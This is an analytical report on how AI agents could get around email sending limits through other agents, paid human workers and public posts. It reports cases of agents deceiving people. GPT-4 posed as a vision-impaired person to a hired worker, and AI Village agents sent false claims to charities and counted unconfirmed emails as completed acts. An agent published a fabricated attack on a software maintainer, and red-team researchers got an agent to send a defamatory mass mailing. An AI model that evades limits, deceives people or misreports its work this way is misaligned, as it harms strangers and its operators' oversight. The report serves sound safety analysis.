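When an agent emails a stranger's agent, its operator sees one ordinary message. If the stranger's agent passes the message on, it does so from another account, under another operator's rules. The first agent's operator may have no record of the second message.

Suppose the agent asks 50 other agents to forward its message to 50 more each, and one in ten complies at every step. Five agents then write to 250 recipients, 25 of those write to 1,250, and 125 of those write to 6,250. The next round would go to 31,250 recipients, more than the company's whole list, although the first agent sent only its permitted 50 emails. If every agent checked its inbox each half hour, that round would go out within about two hours.

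The size of each layer is

recipients in layer *k* = *m* × (*mp*)^(*k* − 1)

where *m* is the number of recipients each agent writes to and *p* is the share of recipients that comply. The product *mp* is the average number of new senders that each sender recruits. The relay grows if this is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, just as an epidemic does. With 50 recipients each, the threshold is a compliance rate of one in 50:

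| Share that comply | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total if the relay continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 | 6,250 | Grows until it runs short of new agents |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Grows by about 50 a layer, until chance ends it |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 25 | About 13 | About 6 | About 100 |

Below the threshold, the average total is *m* ÷ (1 − *mp*), so a relay in which one in 100 complies still doubles the first agent's reach.

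A low sending limit is more useful against a relay than against a mailing service. If every agent could write to only ten others, more than one in ten would have to comply for the relay to grow. But the strangers' operators, not the small company, set the limits that matter.

The calculation also assumes that every recipient is an agent that hasn't yet received the message, but real contact lists overlap and many addresses belong to people. If one recipient in five were an agent able to send email, one in ten of those agents would have to comply just to keep the relay from shrinking.

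In laboratory tests, text written to take control of agents has produced rates above the threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study of email assistants in which, in one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, each compromised assistant that sent 50 messages would recruit about ten more. The study showed that such spread was feasible but did not show that it had happened on public email. Its detector caught every malicious message in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. According to *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, real attacks would spread more slowly than laboratory ones and succeed less often at each step.

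### Agents that people asked to spread a message

An agent may be able to get help with a mailing by asking other agents, without taking control of them. The closest evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty AI researchers were invited to interact with a group of working agents for two weeks and try to make them misbehave. The paper names six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run programs, use email, and talk to people and one another on Discord. Each had an owner who set it up, but other people could also give it instructions.

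The most relevant test, case 11, took place after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening the owner and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the person on Moltbook, a social site for agents. Ash sent the defamatory warning to its whole mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension.

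Within minutes, several recipients contacted the researcher about the email. One false message had caused somebody else's agent to send a mass mailing. The paper doesn't report that any other agent passed the warning on, so the case demonstrates only the first step of a relay.

Ash also believed that the request came from its owner, whose instructions it was supposed to follow. A stranger's agent that asked openly might have less success. But in other tests, agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. An agent might also agree to a polite request to forward a company's newsletter.

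Case 12 had the opposite result. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook. The notice contained encoded instructions for other agents to email their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false claim about data loss. The agent decoded the text, recognised its purpose and refused to post it. It also refused to follow similar instructions hidden in an image.

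Ash received a plain request from someone it took for its owner, while the agent in case 12 received disguised instructions from someone else. Either difference could explain the results.

In two other cases, agents shared information with each other without being asked. In case 10, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit. Ash then sent the link to another agent, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too. In case 16, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was using the same suspicious approach on both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying with that person's requests for files. Warnings like Doug's could slow a relay by lowering the share of agents that comply.

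Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. They didn't document every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so these cases can't establish whether more than one agent in 50 would comply. People also started most of the agents' actions, whereas a relay needs agents to act on messages without waiting for a person.

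### Moltbook

Moltbook, a much larger setting, lets agents make requests of strangers' agents. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, it launched on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site.

Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by then, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active ones. Mass registration may explain much of the difference. The security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If each of those accounts posted once a day, together they could publish 500,000 posts daily without any one account looking unusually active.

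The site had some of the conditions a relay needs. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging action. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding that chains of contact joined nearly all active agents within a day. That finding also suggested that agents mostly broadcast rather than engaging with each other.

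Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found little conversation among the 1.3 million posts they collected over 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comments, and among authors whose posts did, 91% never commented in their own thread. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents went both ways, compared with 22–60% on sites used by people.

Even when agents responded to a post, it had little lasting effect on them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared what agents posted before and after they commented on another agent's post. On average, their later posts were no more similar to that post than their earlier ones. The researchers got much the same result when they substituted random posts from the same day. They also found no agents that stayed influential for long.

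After removing one large spam campaign, *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched about 700,000 posts for requests designed to spread themselves and found roughly 2,000 candidates, written by about 400 agents. The most prominent advertised a Moltbook community and included text for other agents to copy into their own posts. In each group of similar posts, one or a few agents had written nearly all the posts, and only a small share were reposts by other agents.

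Agents did respond to each other somewhat. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. These reactions are some evidence that agents would relay messages for another agent, but the rarity of reposts is stronger evidence against it.

All these studies examined activity on Moltbook itself. If an agent read a request there and then emailed 50 people, the researchers would not have seen the emails. The low rate of reposting makes a large hidden relay less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

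Agents responded much more strongly to Moltbook's own instructions. Under the standard set-up, an agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Around 1 March, Moltbook changed the checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The site had long encouraged agents to upvote good comments, but upvoting increased only after it became an explicit step on the checklist. A line in the checklist could therefore get far more agents to act than a request in a post could.

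Limits on new agents also seemed to work. On 8 February, Moltbook capped an agent's first 24 hours at three posts, 20 comments and one new community. Average first-day actions then fell by 88%, from about 33 to four. Most of the reduction was in comments, because agents had averaged fewer than four posts even before the cap. They still averaged 3.57 posts afterwards, slightly above the cap of three, so the site may not have enforced the post limit strictly.

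### When one person controls all the agents

Much of the unwanted activity on Moltbook didn't depend on agents persuading each other. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and could configure agents to send spam. It also describes people bypassing the site's checks and running high-volume spam campaigns. A person who controls 400 agents can have all of them send a message, so getting agents to comply is much less of an obstacle than in a relay.

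*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls the most advanced form of this a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep stable identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. A single person could run thousands of these identities. A thousand agents sending 50 messages each a day would send 50,000 in total. The person in charge would have no reason to set a lower limit, so only the platforms' limits would apply.

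Sending more messages doesn't necessarily reach many more people. In Russia's 2016 Twitter influence campaign, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could be more effective by finding receptive communities and adapting its messages to each one. They present the harms to democracy as possible rather than established, and expect them to depend partly on how platforms choose what to show.

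Varied messages also make a swarm harder to stop. Older detection systems look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as hundreds posting the same text at once, but a swarm can give each agent its own wording and schedule. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor continuously for subtler signs of coordination and let outsiders audit the results. A strict detector might also block real grassroots campaigns, which can produce sudden bursts of similar messages when people agree to write about the same cause. Platforms may be reluctant to look closely because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that their advertising income depends on.

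## Can an agent pay people to send for it?

An agent that can't persuade other agents to pass on its message might pay people to do it. Online labour marketplaces already let customers pay strangers to do small jobs, and one, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people.

### From a posted task to a payment

RentAHuman gives agents a programming interface and an MCP connector. According to the connector's documentation, an agent can register with a name and an email address, without a human operator. It then posts a task with a description, a price and 1 to 500 places. People apply, and the agent accepts as many as it needs.

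The marketplace holds the payment in escrow during the job, so neither side can take it. Workers usually upload a photo to prove that they have finished (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*). The agent checks the proof and approves the payment. If it finds the work unsatisfactory, it can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

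Payment can involve the operator again. When an agent with a standard account hires a particular worker, it receives a link to a card payment page. An agent without a card needs someone to pay for it, and that person could ask what the job is. An agent with its own digital wallet might not need that person, because the marketplace also accepts a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*.

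The small company's email limit would not detect any of this, but a counter covering every tool would. To hire 500 people, the agent would need one call to post the task and 500 to accept the applicants, plus any needed to give each worker a different part of the list. If those workers reached all 20,000 addresses, the agent would reach at most 40 recipients per call, compared with about 740 for the 27-call campaign through a mailing service.

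The agent can also reach workers without hiring them. When the agent starts a conversation with a worker, RentAHuman emails that person a preview of the message. The marketplace sends each person at most one such email every four hours, but this doesn't limit how many workers hear from the same agent.

### Why checks for machines let a hired person through

A hired person has a home internet connection, an ordinary browser and perhaps a ten-year-old account. A website's bot checks correctly identify the sender as a person, but they don't show who paid for the message. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) argue in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that paying real people for social media activity evades platforms' systems for recognising bots by their behaviour.

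Sending limits don't help much either, because a worker who emails 40 people stays below both Gmail's limit and the company's own. The messages come from the workers' addresses, so complaints would not directly harm the reputation of the company's domain. A spam filter could still connect the messages if they all had the same wording or linked to the same website.

### Paid help before RentAHuman

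People were paying others to send bulk messages long before agents could. *Dirty Jobs*, a 2011 study by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, analysed more than seven years of data from the freelance site Freelancer.com. About 65–70% of the more than 84,000 jobs appeared legitimate, according to a summary by Krebs on Security. The rest fell into four main classes of abuse, including posting adverts and sending bulk email. Buyers could also get a thousand Facebook "friends" for $26, supplied largely by manual labour.

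The best-known case of an AI model using a hired worker comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA. Joseph Cox reported in *Vice* that the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the result.

The idea of hiring someone came from ARC Evals, the centre's testing team. In instructions it later released, the team told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human. The team also gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The test is therefore evidence that a model could deceive a worker, but not that it would choose to hire one by itself. ARC Evals later noted that the exchange came from an early version of its methods and had received more attention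 than it expected.

### What people and agents posted on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after it opened. Two researchers independently judged whether each task was relevant to security and then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse:

| Class | Tasks | Median price per worker | Most places in one task |
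|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Exploiting referral rewards | 5 | $4 | 50 |

The study's abstract gives a median price of $25 per worker for the abusive tasks, but that figure covers nearly all the tasks on the site. Four of the six classes had much lower medians.

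"Abuse" is also a broad label here. The largest of the six classes includes a request for photographs of a glacier and seven requests to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The library calls are relevant to mass messaging because software paid people to contact an outsider and report the answers back. But the calls all went to one organisation, and none of the six classes involves emailing a list of people.

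The social media tasks, which paid $1 each for following accounts or leaving comments and had as many as 500 places, come closer. They make an account look popular but don't necessarily deliver a message to anyone. A paid post would deliver one to the worker's own followers. If 500 workers with 100 followers each posted the company's message, it could appear in up to 50,000 feeds, although many followers would probably never see it.

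### Did agents post the tasks themselves?

Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels (47 through the MCP connector and 52 through the programming interface). The other 204 came through a web login, which either a person or a bot controlling a browser could have used, so the researchers treat 99 as the minimum number of automated posts.

That figure isn't a minimum for autonomous agents, because a person can write a short program that posts tasks, or tell an agent exactly what to post and approve each one. Timing provides some evidence of automation. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, a median of 28 seconds apart. Few people would write job adverts that quickly by hand, but a script could post them at that speed without any AI making decisions.

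An account named "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design jobs, provides more suggestive evidence. It seems to have been a coding assistant hiring people for parts of its own work, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was running the account.

The marketplace's labels didn't settle the matter, because they described the requester as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later found more variety in a snapshot from 31 May, in which 72 of 779 genuine task listings had a label naming an agent or bot. These listings came from only 20 displayed names, however, and either users or the platforms had chosen the labels. Becher describes a *Wired* journalist who tried to get work on the site and found company founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to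 promote their start-ups.

### Five hundred workers at a dollar each

Suppose the small company's agent matches the largest social media task by offering $1 each to 500 workers. If each worker wrote to 40 people, they would cover all 20,000 addresses for $500, or 2.5 cents per recipient.

Most places on RentAHuman stayed empty, though. A table in Mehta and Deshkumar's study gives an overall fill rate of 0.8%. The text instead reports 295 filled places, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 available, but mistakenly presents this as 295 of the 303 tasks. Other figures in the study give the agent slightly better or worse prospects:

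| Assumption | Workers hired | People reached | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every place filled | 500 | 20,000 | $500 |
| Average of the nine partly filled tasks | About 22 | About 860 | $22 |
| 2.4% of places filled | 12 | 480 | $12 |
| 0.8% of places filled | 4 | 160 | $4 |
| Rate for tasks posted through MCP (0.3%) | 1 or 2 | 40–80 | $1–2 |

Even at the lowest figure, the agent could meet or exceed its operator's intended limit of 50 people a day, but at any of the observed rates it would get through only a small part of the list.

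Workers submitted at least 29,953 applications, more than twice the number of places, but requesters accepted very few of them, so the empty places don't show that people refused the work. The applications were unevenly spread, with one task drawing 7,815. An agent that accepted everyone who applied could fill considerably more places than the table suggests.

Some requesters may also have received work without filling a place. One of the researchers applied for a social media task, followed the Instagram page as instructed and submitted a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. This might mean that the practice was common, or that requesters closed tasks they no longer wanted.

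The price in the example is probably too low. A dollar bought a few clicks, and writing to 40 strangers takes longer and could get the worker's email account suspended. At the site's median price of $25, 500 workers would cost $12,500, or about 63 cents per recipient.

Buying accounts would give the agent more control over the messages. A worker would complete the puzzle and phone check, and the agent could then send the messages itself, though its behaviour might still look automated. Tasks on RentAHuman offered $12 to $15 for each new email account, and one with 15 places attracted 87 applications. At those prices, 400 accounts would cost $4,800 to $6,000, compared with about $40 for the phone codes alone.

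### Can the marketplace screen out these tasks?

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on the 303 tasks. Some checked for mentions of creating accounts, sharing passwords or keeping the work confidential. Another flagged tasks that moved the conversation or payment to an outside app. The rule that matched the most tasks, 35, checked for many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, and the researchers considered 51 of them abusive and one harmless.

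That result would probably be worse in practice. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same 303 tasks, so the test doesn't measure how well the rules would work on new tasks. They also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms. The number of abusive tasks is also uncertain, since the six classes contain only 35 in total.

The small company's task, with 500 places at $1 each, would presumably match the rule about cheap, large tasks. But Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a requester could reword an advert or split a large task into several small ones. They suggest more flexible software to catch reworded tasks, a limit on how many tasks each account can post, and human approval for tasks with many places. The limit would make splitting a task harder, as long as the requester couldn't open more accounts.

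Researchers at UC San Diego tried better text analysis in 2011. They used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words that tend to appear together, to look for abusive jobs on Freelancer.com, and concluded that it could automate much of the monitoring.

Established marketplaces already ban much of this work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people for short online tasks, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits spam, unsolicited contact and tasks that promote a site or opinion. Fiverr's *Community Standards* forbid artificial followers and fake reviews, and fake reviews can lead to permanent suspension. The same rules apply to honest companies that want help with marketing.

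### Changes since the first study

RentAHuman signed up workers much faster than it found jobs for them. In its first days, it claimed about 81,000 workers and only 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Becher reported that by March it had more than 590,000 workers but only about 5,500 completed jobs. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

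The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described a site that paid workers in cryptocurrency when it opened. By July, payments ran through cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. This change makes an abusive mailing easier for investigators to trace.

The company now focuses on work in the physical world. *RentAHuman*, a profile by its start-up investor Y Combinator, mentions recording household chores to train robots and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. On its home page, the company also offers to put a customer's sign on a busy street corner, which would reach passers-by without using any addresses.

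In YeckehZaare's May snapshot, 123 of the 779 listings still required workers to post something publicly, and 190 required them to use or verify an outside account. These counts don't separate advertising from other posts. More than half the listings were already cancelled. The two rival marketplaces that YeckehZaare checked had one listing between them, so an agent looking for hundreds of paid senders would have had few other sites of this kind to try.

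### How useful would hired people be?

Hiring people is a slow and expensive way to send a simple email to a long list. The agent has to choose the workers, divide up the addresses and check hundreds of pieces of proof, some of which could be fake. It also has to show each worker part of the company's customer list. Any of the 500 workers could report the task or keep the addresses.

However, workers can only object to what they notice. JURIST's commentary argues that an agent could split a harmful project into errands so small that no worker would see its purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that responsibility becomes diffuse when a person instructs an agent that then instructs a worker. Someone paid to tell 40 people about a company's new product might think it was an ordinary job, without realizing it was one five-hundredth of a mass mailing.

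Whether this route is the hardest to detect depends on who is looking. A mailbox provider sees 500 ordinary people, each sending a few dozen emails. The marketplace has the advert, applications and payment records in one place, and the advert may be public. The company could find out by checking its agent's tool use and spending.

An agent would get more from hiring one person to complete a step it couldn't. Some referral tasks on RentAHuman paid workers $3 to $5 to register with cryptocurrency exchanges and pass an identity check. If a worker did the same at a mailing service, the agent could use that account to reach the whole list without hiring anyone else. The service's records would name the worker instead of the agent's operator, making it harder to establish who was liable.

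## What happens when an agent publishes something that others pass on?

Hired people, mailing services and other agents all have to address a message to somebody, but an agent can publish a blog post, press release, dataset or new version of a code package without choosing recipients. Readers find it themselves, and some pass it on.

The small company's agent could publish an article on the company's website without sending any emails, so its count would stay at zero no matter how many people read it. But the agent couldn't control who got the message. Its list of 20,000 addresses would be no help, and even 20,000 readers might not include any customers. Most readers would also have chosen to open the page, so reaching them wouldn't count as mass messaging.

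### How far a published item spreads

Suppose *n* people see an item first, and each passes it on to *R* others on average. The next round has *nR* readers, the one after that has *nR*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total is

*n* + *nR* + *nR*² + … = *n* ÷ (1 − *R*)

The same sum gave the size of a relay of agents, but here people do the forwarding. With 200 first readers, the totals are:

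| *R* | Expected readers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 |

If *R* is above 1, the expected audience keeps growing, as a relay does.

An agent can increase *n* by posting links in more places, and it can try to write something people will want to share. But readers decide *R*, which affects the audience size more. Doubling *n* doubles the audience, while raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the audience ten times as large. An operator who read the article beforehand could hardly predict such a small difference in *R*.

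Luck also matters more as *R* approaches 1. If sharing varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), an article's audience typically differs from the average by about 420 readers (one standard deviation) when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 0.99, the figure is about 14,000, so two equally appealing articles could end up with very different audiences.

This kind of spread is slow. At an *R* of 0.99, an article would need 68 rounds of sharing to reach half of its expected 20,000 readers. Faster spread usually depends on a few people with large audiences, such as journalists, but the formula averages them with everyone else. If one reader passes an article to 9,000 people and 9,999 others pass it to nobody, *R* is still 0.9.

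Most items have a low *R* and don't spread far beyond their first readers. For example, most of the Moltbook posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected drew no comments.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post that became international news. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, and its job was to fix bugs in scientific software. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change.

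In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to help them learn how the project works.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and personal information. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and made up some of the details. It published the post on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the declined request. In its log of the day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent noted that it had made the post "a permanent public record".

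The comment mentioned Shambaugh's username, so GitHub may have notified him. Other people had to come across the post or hear about it from someone else.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* traces the post's early spread. The agent published it 30 to 40 minutes after Shambaugh closed the request. The agent's comment drew 245 thumbs-down and seven thumbs-up. The story then reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where two threads collected about 3,000 points and 1,500 comments. Several news outlets covered it within 48 hours. The agent's GitHub account had only 169 followers at the time, so almost all of this attention came from people passing the story on.

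Much of what others passed on was Shambaugh's reply, which he published on 12 February. Willison (2026) linked to it the same day. A week later, Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, quoted the reply's summary and pointed readers to a *Wall Street Journal* article. Spiers also wrote a *New York Times* column about the story and republished it with notes (*Revenge of the Angry Bot*).

Many readers therefore learned of the agent's attack without reading it. Which version they saw seems to have affected their opinion. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he came across sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. That is one person's impression, and people who followed those links may already have differed from other readers.

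The agent could not stop the story from spreading. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent apologised on 11 February, the day before the story reached the top of Hacker News. Some later versions contained new errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site later withdrew the article and admitted the mistake.

### What the operator said

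The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later and described the project as a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator recalled telling the agent to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read about its activity instead of getting messages from it.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it appeared. Most of the operator's instructions were only a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the post.

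The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, not to "stand down" when the agent was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent may have written parts of the file itself, because OpenClaw lets agents edit these instructions.

Nobody has been able to verify the statement. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent. Activity records support the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. No one person could have steered it the whole time, but someone could have stepped in for the hour or two that the post required.

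Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* was more sceptical about what the case meant. It pointed to a blog template with blanks such as "[topic]" and "[main point]". The template made it look as if someone had told the agent to write up everything it did, however dull, which fits the operator's account.

Whoever was responsible, there is no sign that the agent was trying to get around a sending limit or reach thousands of people. Shambaugh saw little reason for anyone to have expected the post to go viral. Longterm Wiki counted 26 posts on the agent's blog over five days, and the news coverage centred on one of them. The case shows that an agent's post can reach a huge audience, but it doesn't show that an agent can plan on this happening.

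### How Moltbook reached the public

People could read Moltbook, and they shared screenshots of its strangest posts. Comments from famous people also drew attention to it. The Associated Press (2026) quoted Elon Musk as saying the site's launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which computers might surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also praised the site, though he later became much more critical of it.

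Karpathy shared screenshots of a post calling for private spaces where people couldn't watch the agents talk. According to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* found that a person pretending to be an agent had written the post.

Harlan Stewart, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication (Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*). Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist (Fortune, 2026). Screenshots don't link to their source, so most people who shared these had no easy way to find this out.

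*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for the origins of the site's best-known themes, including claims of consciousness, a new religion and hostility to humans. None had started with an agent whose posting times clearly suggested it was acting on its own. After the site restarted, anti-human content became about seven times less common, which suggests that people had been keeping it going. The study attributes the spread to people who shared these posts because they were looking for signs of sentience in AI. That explanation is plausible, although timing can't prove who wrote a particular post.

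A message's *R* can therefore be higher when its author appears to be autonomous. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) made a related criticism of AI safety research, arguing that stories of dangerous machines attract funding and front-page coverage that duller findings do not.

This gives people a reason to publish through an agent even when they could post the message themselves. According to RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), Esteban Ponce de León of DFR Lab, which studies disinformation, warned that people could also use the agent as a "deniability shield". Readers would blame the agent for words a person told it to write.

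### Subscribers who receive every update

Some readers arrange to receive new items automatically. They may use a program that regularly checks a blog's feed, which is a machine-readable list of its latest posts. They may also ask a blogging service to email them each new post, or a code-hosting site to alert them when a package changes.

Publishing to these readers is almost the same as sending them a message. If the small company's blog had 20,000 email subscribers, the agent could reach all of them with one article.

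Subscribers raise *n* directly. With *s* subscribers and *v* other early readers, the expected audience is

(*s* + *v*) ÷ (1 − *R*)

if both groups share at the same rate. An article with 5,000 subscribers, 200 other early readers and an *R* of 0.5 would reach about 10,400 people. The 5,000 subscribers would receive it even if nobody thought it worth sharing.

Software can also subscribe to a feed and republish its items. For example, Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), a news item about the end of the matplotlib affair, appeared on another website through an unofficial Slashdot feed.

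Before the agent publishes, an operator can usually look up the number of email subscribers, unlike *R*. Download figures for a code package are a much poorer guide to its audience. Automated systems probably account for many of matplotlib's 130 million monthly downloads, and few of the people who install a package read its release notes.

Subscribers, like people who sign up for a newsletter, have asked for only certain kinds of updates. Someone who follows a software package to hear about bug fixes hasn't asked for advertisements in its release notes.

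### What a ban on publishing would cost

An operator could close this route by taking away the agent's ability to publish. That would make the agent less useful than blocking a mailing service would, because publishing is often the work the operator wants done. An agent can't contribute to a public software project without posting its code, or maintain a company's website without changing the pages.

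The tool call alone often doesn't show whether a post is harmful. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), which appeared on the same blog a day before the attack on Shambaugh, is a harmless note about why the agent's first attempt at the matplotlib change had failed. Blocking the blog to stop the later post would have blocked this one too, and the operator would have lost a way to follow the agent's work, although a private log could have served the same purpose.

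A legal ban on publishing through agents could also conflict with free speech protections, because people publish through agents for the same reasons they publish by other means. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much of what people publish from government restrictions, but it doesn't stop an operator from restricting its own agent or a private website from refusing the agent's posts.

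Even Shambaugh did not want to ban this kind of writing altogether. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider the post libellous. "We want people to be able to have this form of speech," he said, but he argued that the same standards couldn't apply to a machine playing a role.

A narrower rule would let the agent write posts but hold each one as a draft until a person approved it, as one software developer suggested in a comment on Shambaugh's blog. This would take far less effort than approving thousands of emails, because one decision would cover the whole audience. But it would work only if someone read the drafts, and an operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" might approve them unread. Even a careful reviewer could judge only the post's content and would not know how many people would share it.

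## Have agents sent in bulk, or posted where they should not, without being told to?

An agent that can send thousands of messages won't necessarily do so unprompted. An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries or when someone directs it, while its propensity is how likely it is to do it when nobody has asked.

Some of the largest cases show only what agents are able to do, not that they do it without being told to. People chose the targets for AkiraBot, a program that spammed contact forms. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash emailed its whole contact list because a researcher told it to. The letters that Schneier published describe an agent making its own choices, but a person may have been behind them.

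Whether an unprompted mass mailing is an evasion depends on whether a restriction applied and whether the agent knew about it and used an intermediary to get around it.

### Three hundred emails to charities and journalists

The best public evidence on whether agents will send in bulk or post where they should not, unprompted, comes from AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage. Agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and pursue a goal that usually changes each week. Each has a computer with internet access and a Google Workspace account. The organisers set the goal and mostly leave the agents to decide how to pursue it.

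In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. They built an online tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and planned to promote it on Reddit. After Reddit blocked their network on 28 October, they switched to email and contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of the day, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), part of the project's public timeline. For their next goal, creating a popular puzzle game, they sent more than 120 marketing emails, according to AI Digest.

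In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counted about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained false statements. For example, the charity Heifer International had turned down the benefits tool, but Claude Opus 4.1 told other charities that Heifer had validated it and was "deploying globally". Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning.

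The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A counter on their sending tool would have overstated how many people they reached, whereas it would understate that number for an agent using a mailing service.

Other models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and o3 sent none. Gemini spent days trying to restore access after its email program froze during the poverty campaign, so its low count isn't good evidence that it was more restrained.

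The agents emailed strangers in bulk without being told to, though nobody had prohibited it. They sent the emails from their own accounts, without an intermediary.

### The thank-you emails

On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The request for "as many" acts encouraged volume, but the agents chose to count each email as a completed act once they had checked that it was sent. By Christmas Day, they had only one confirmed positive response.

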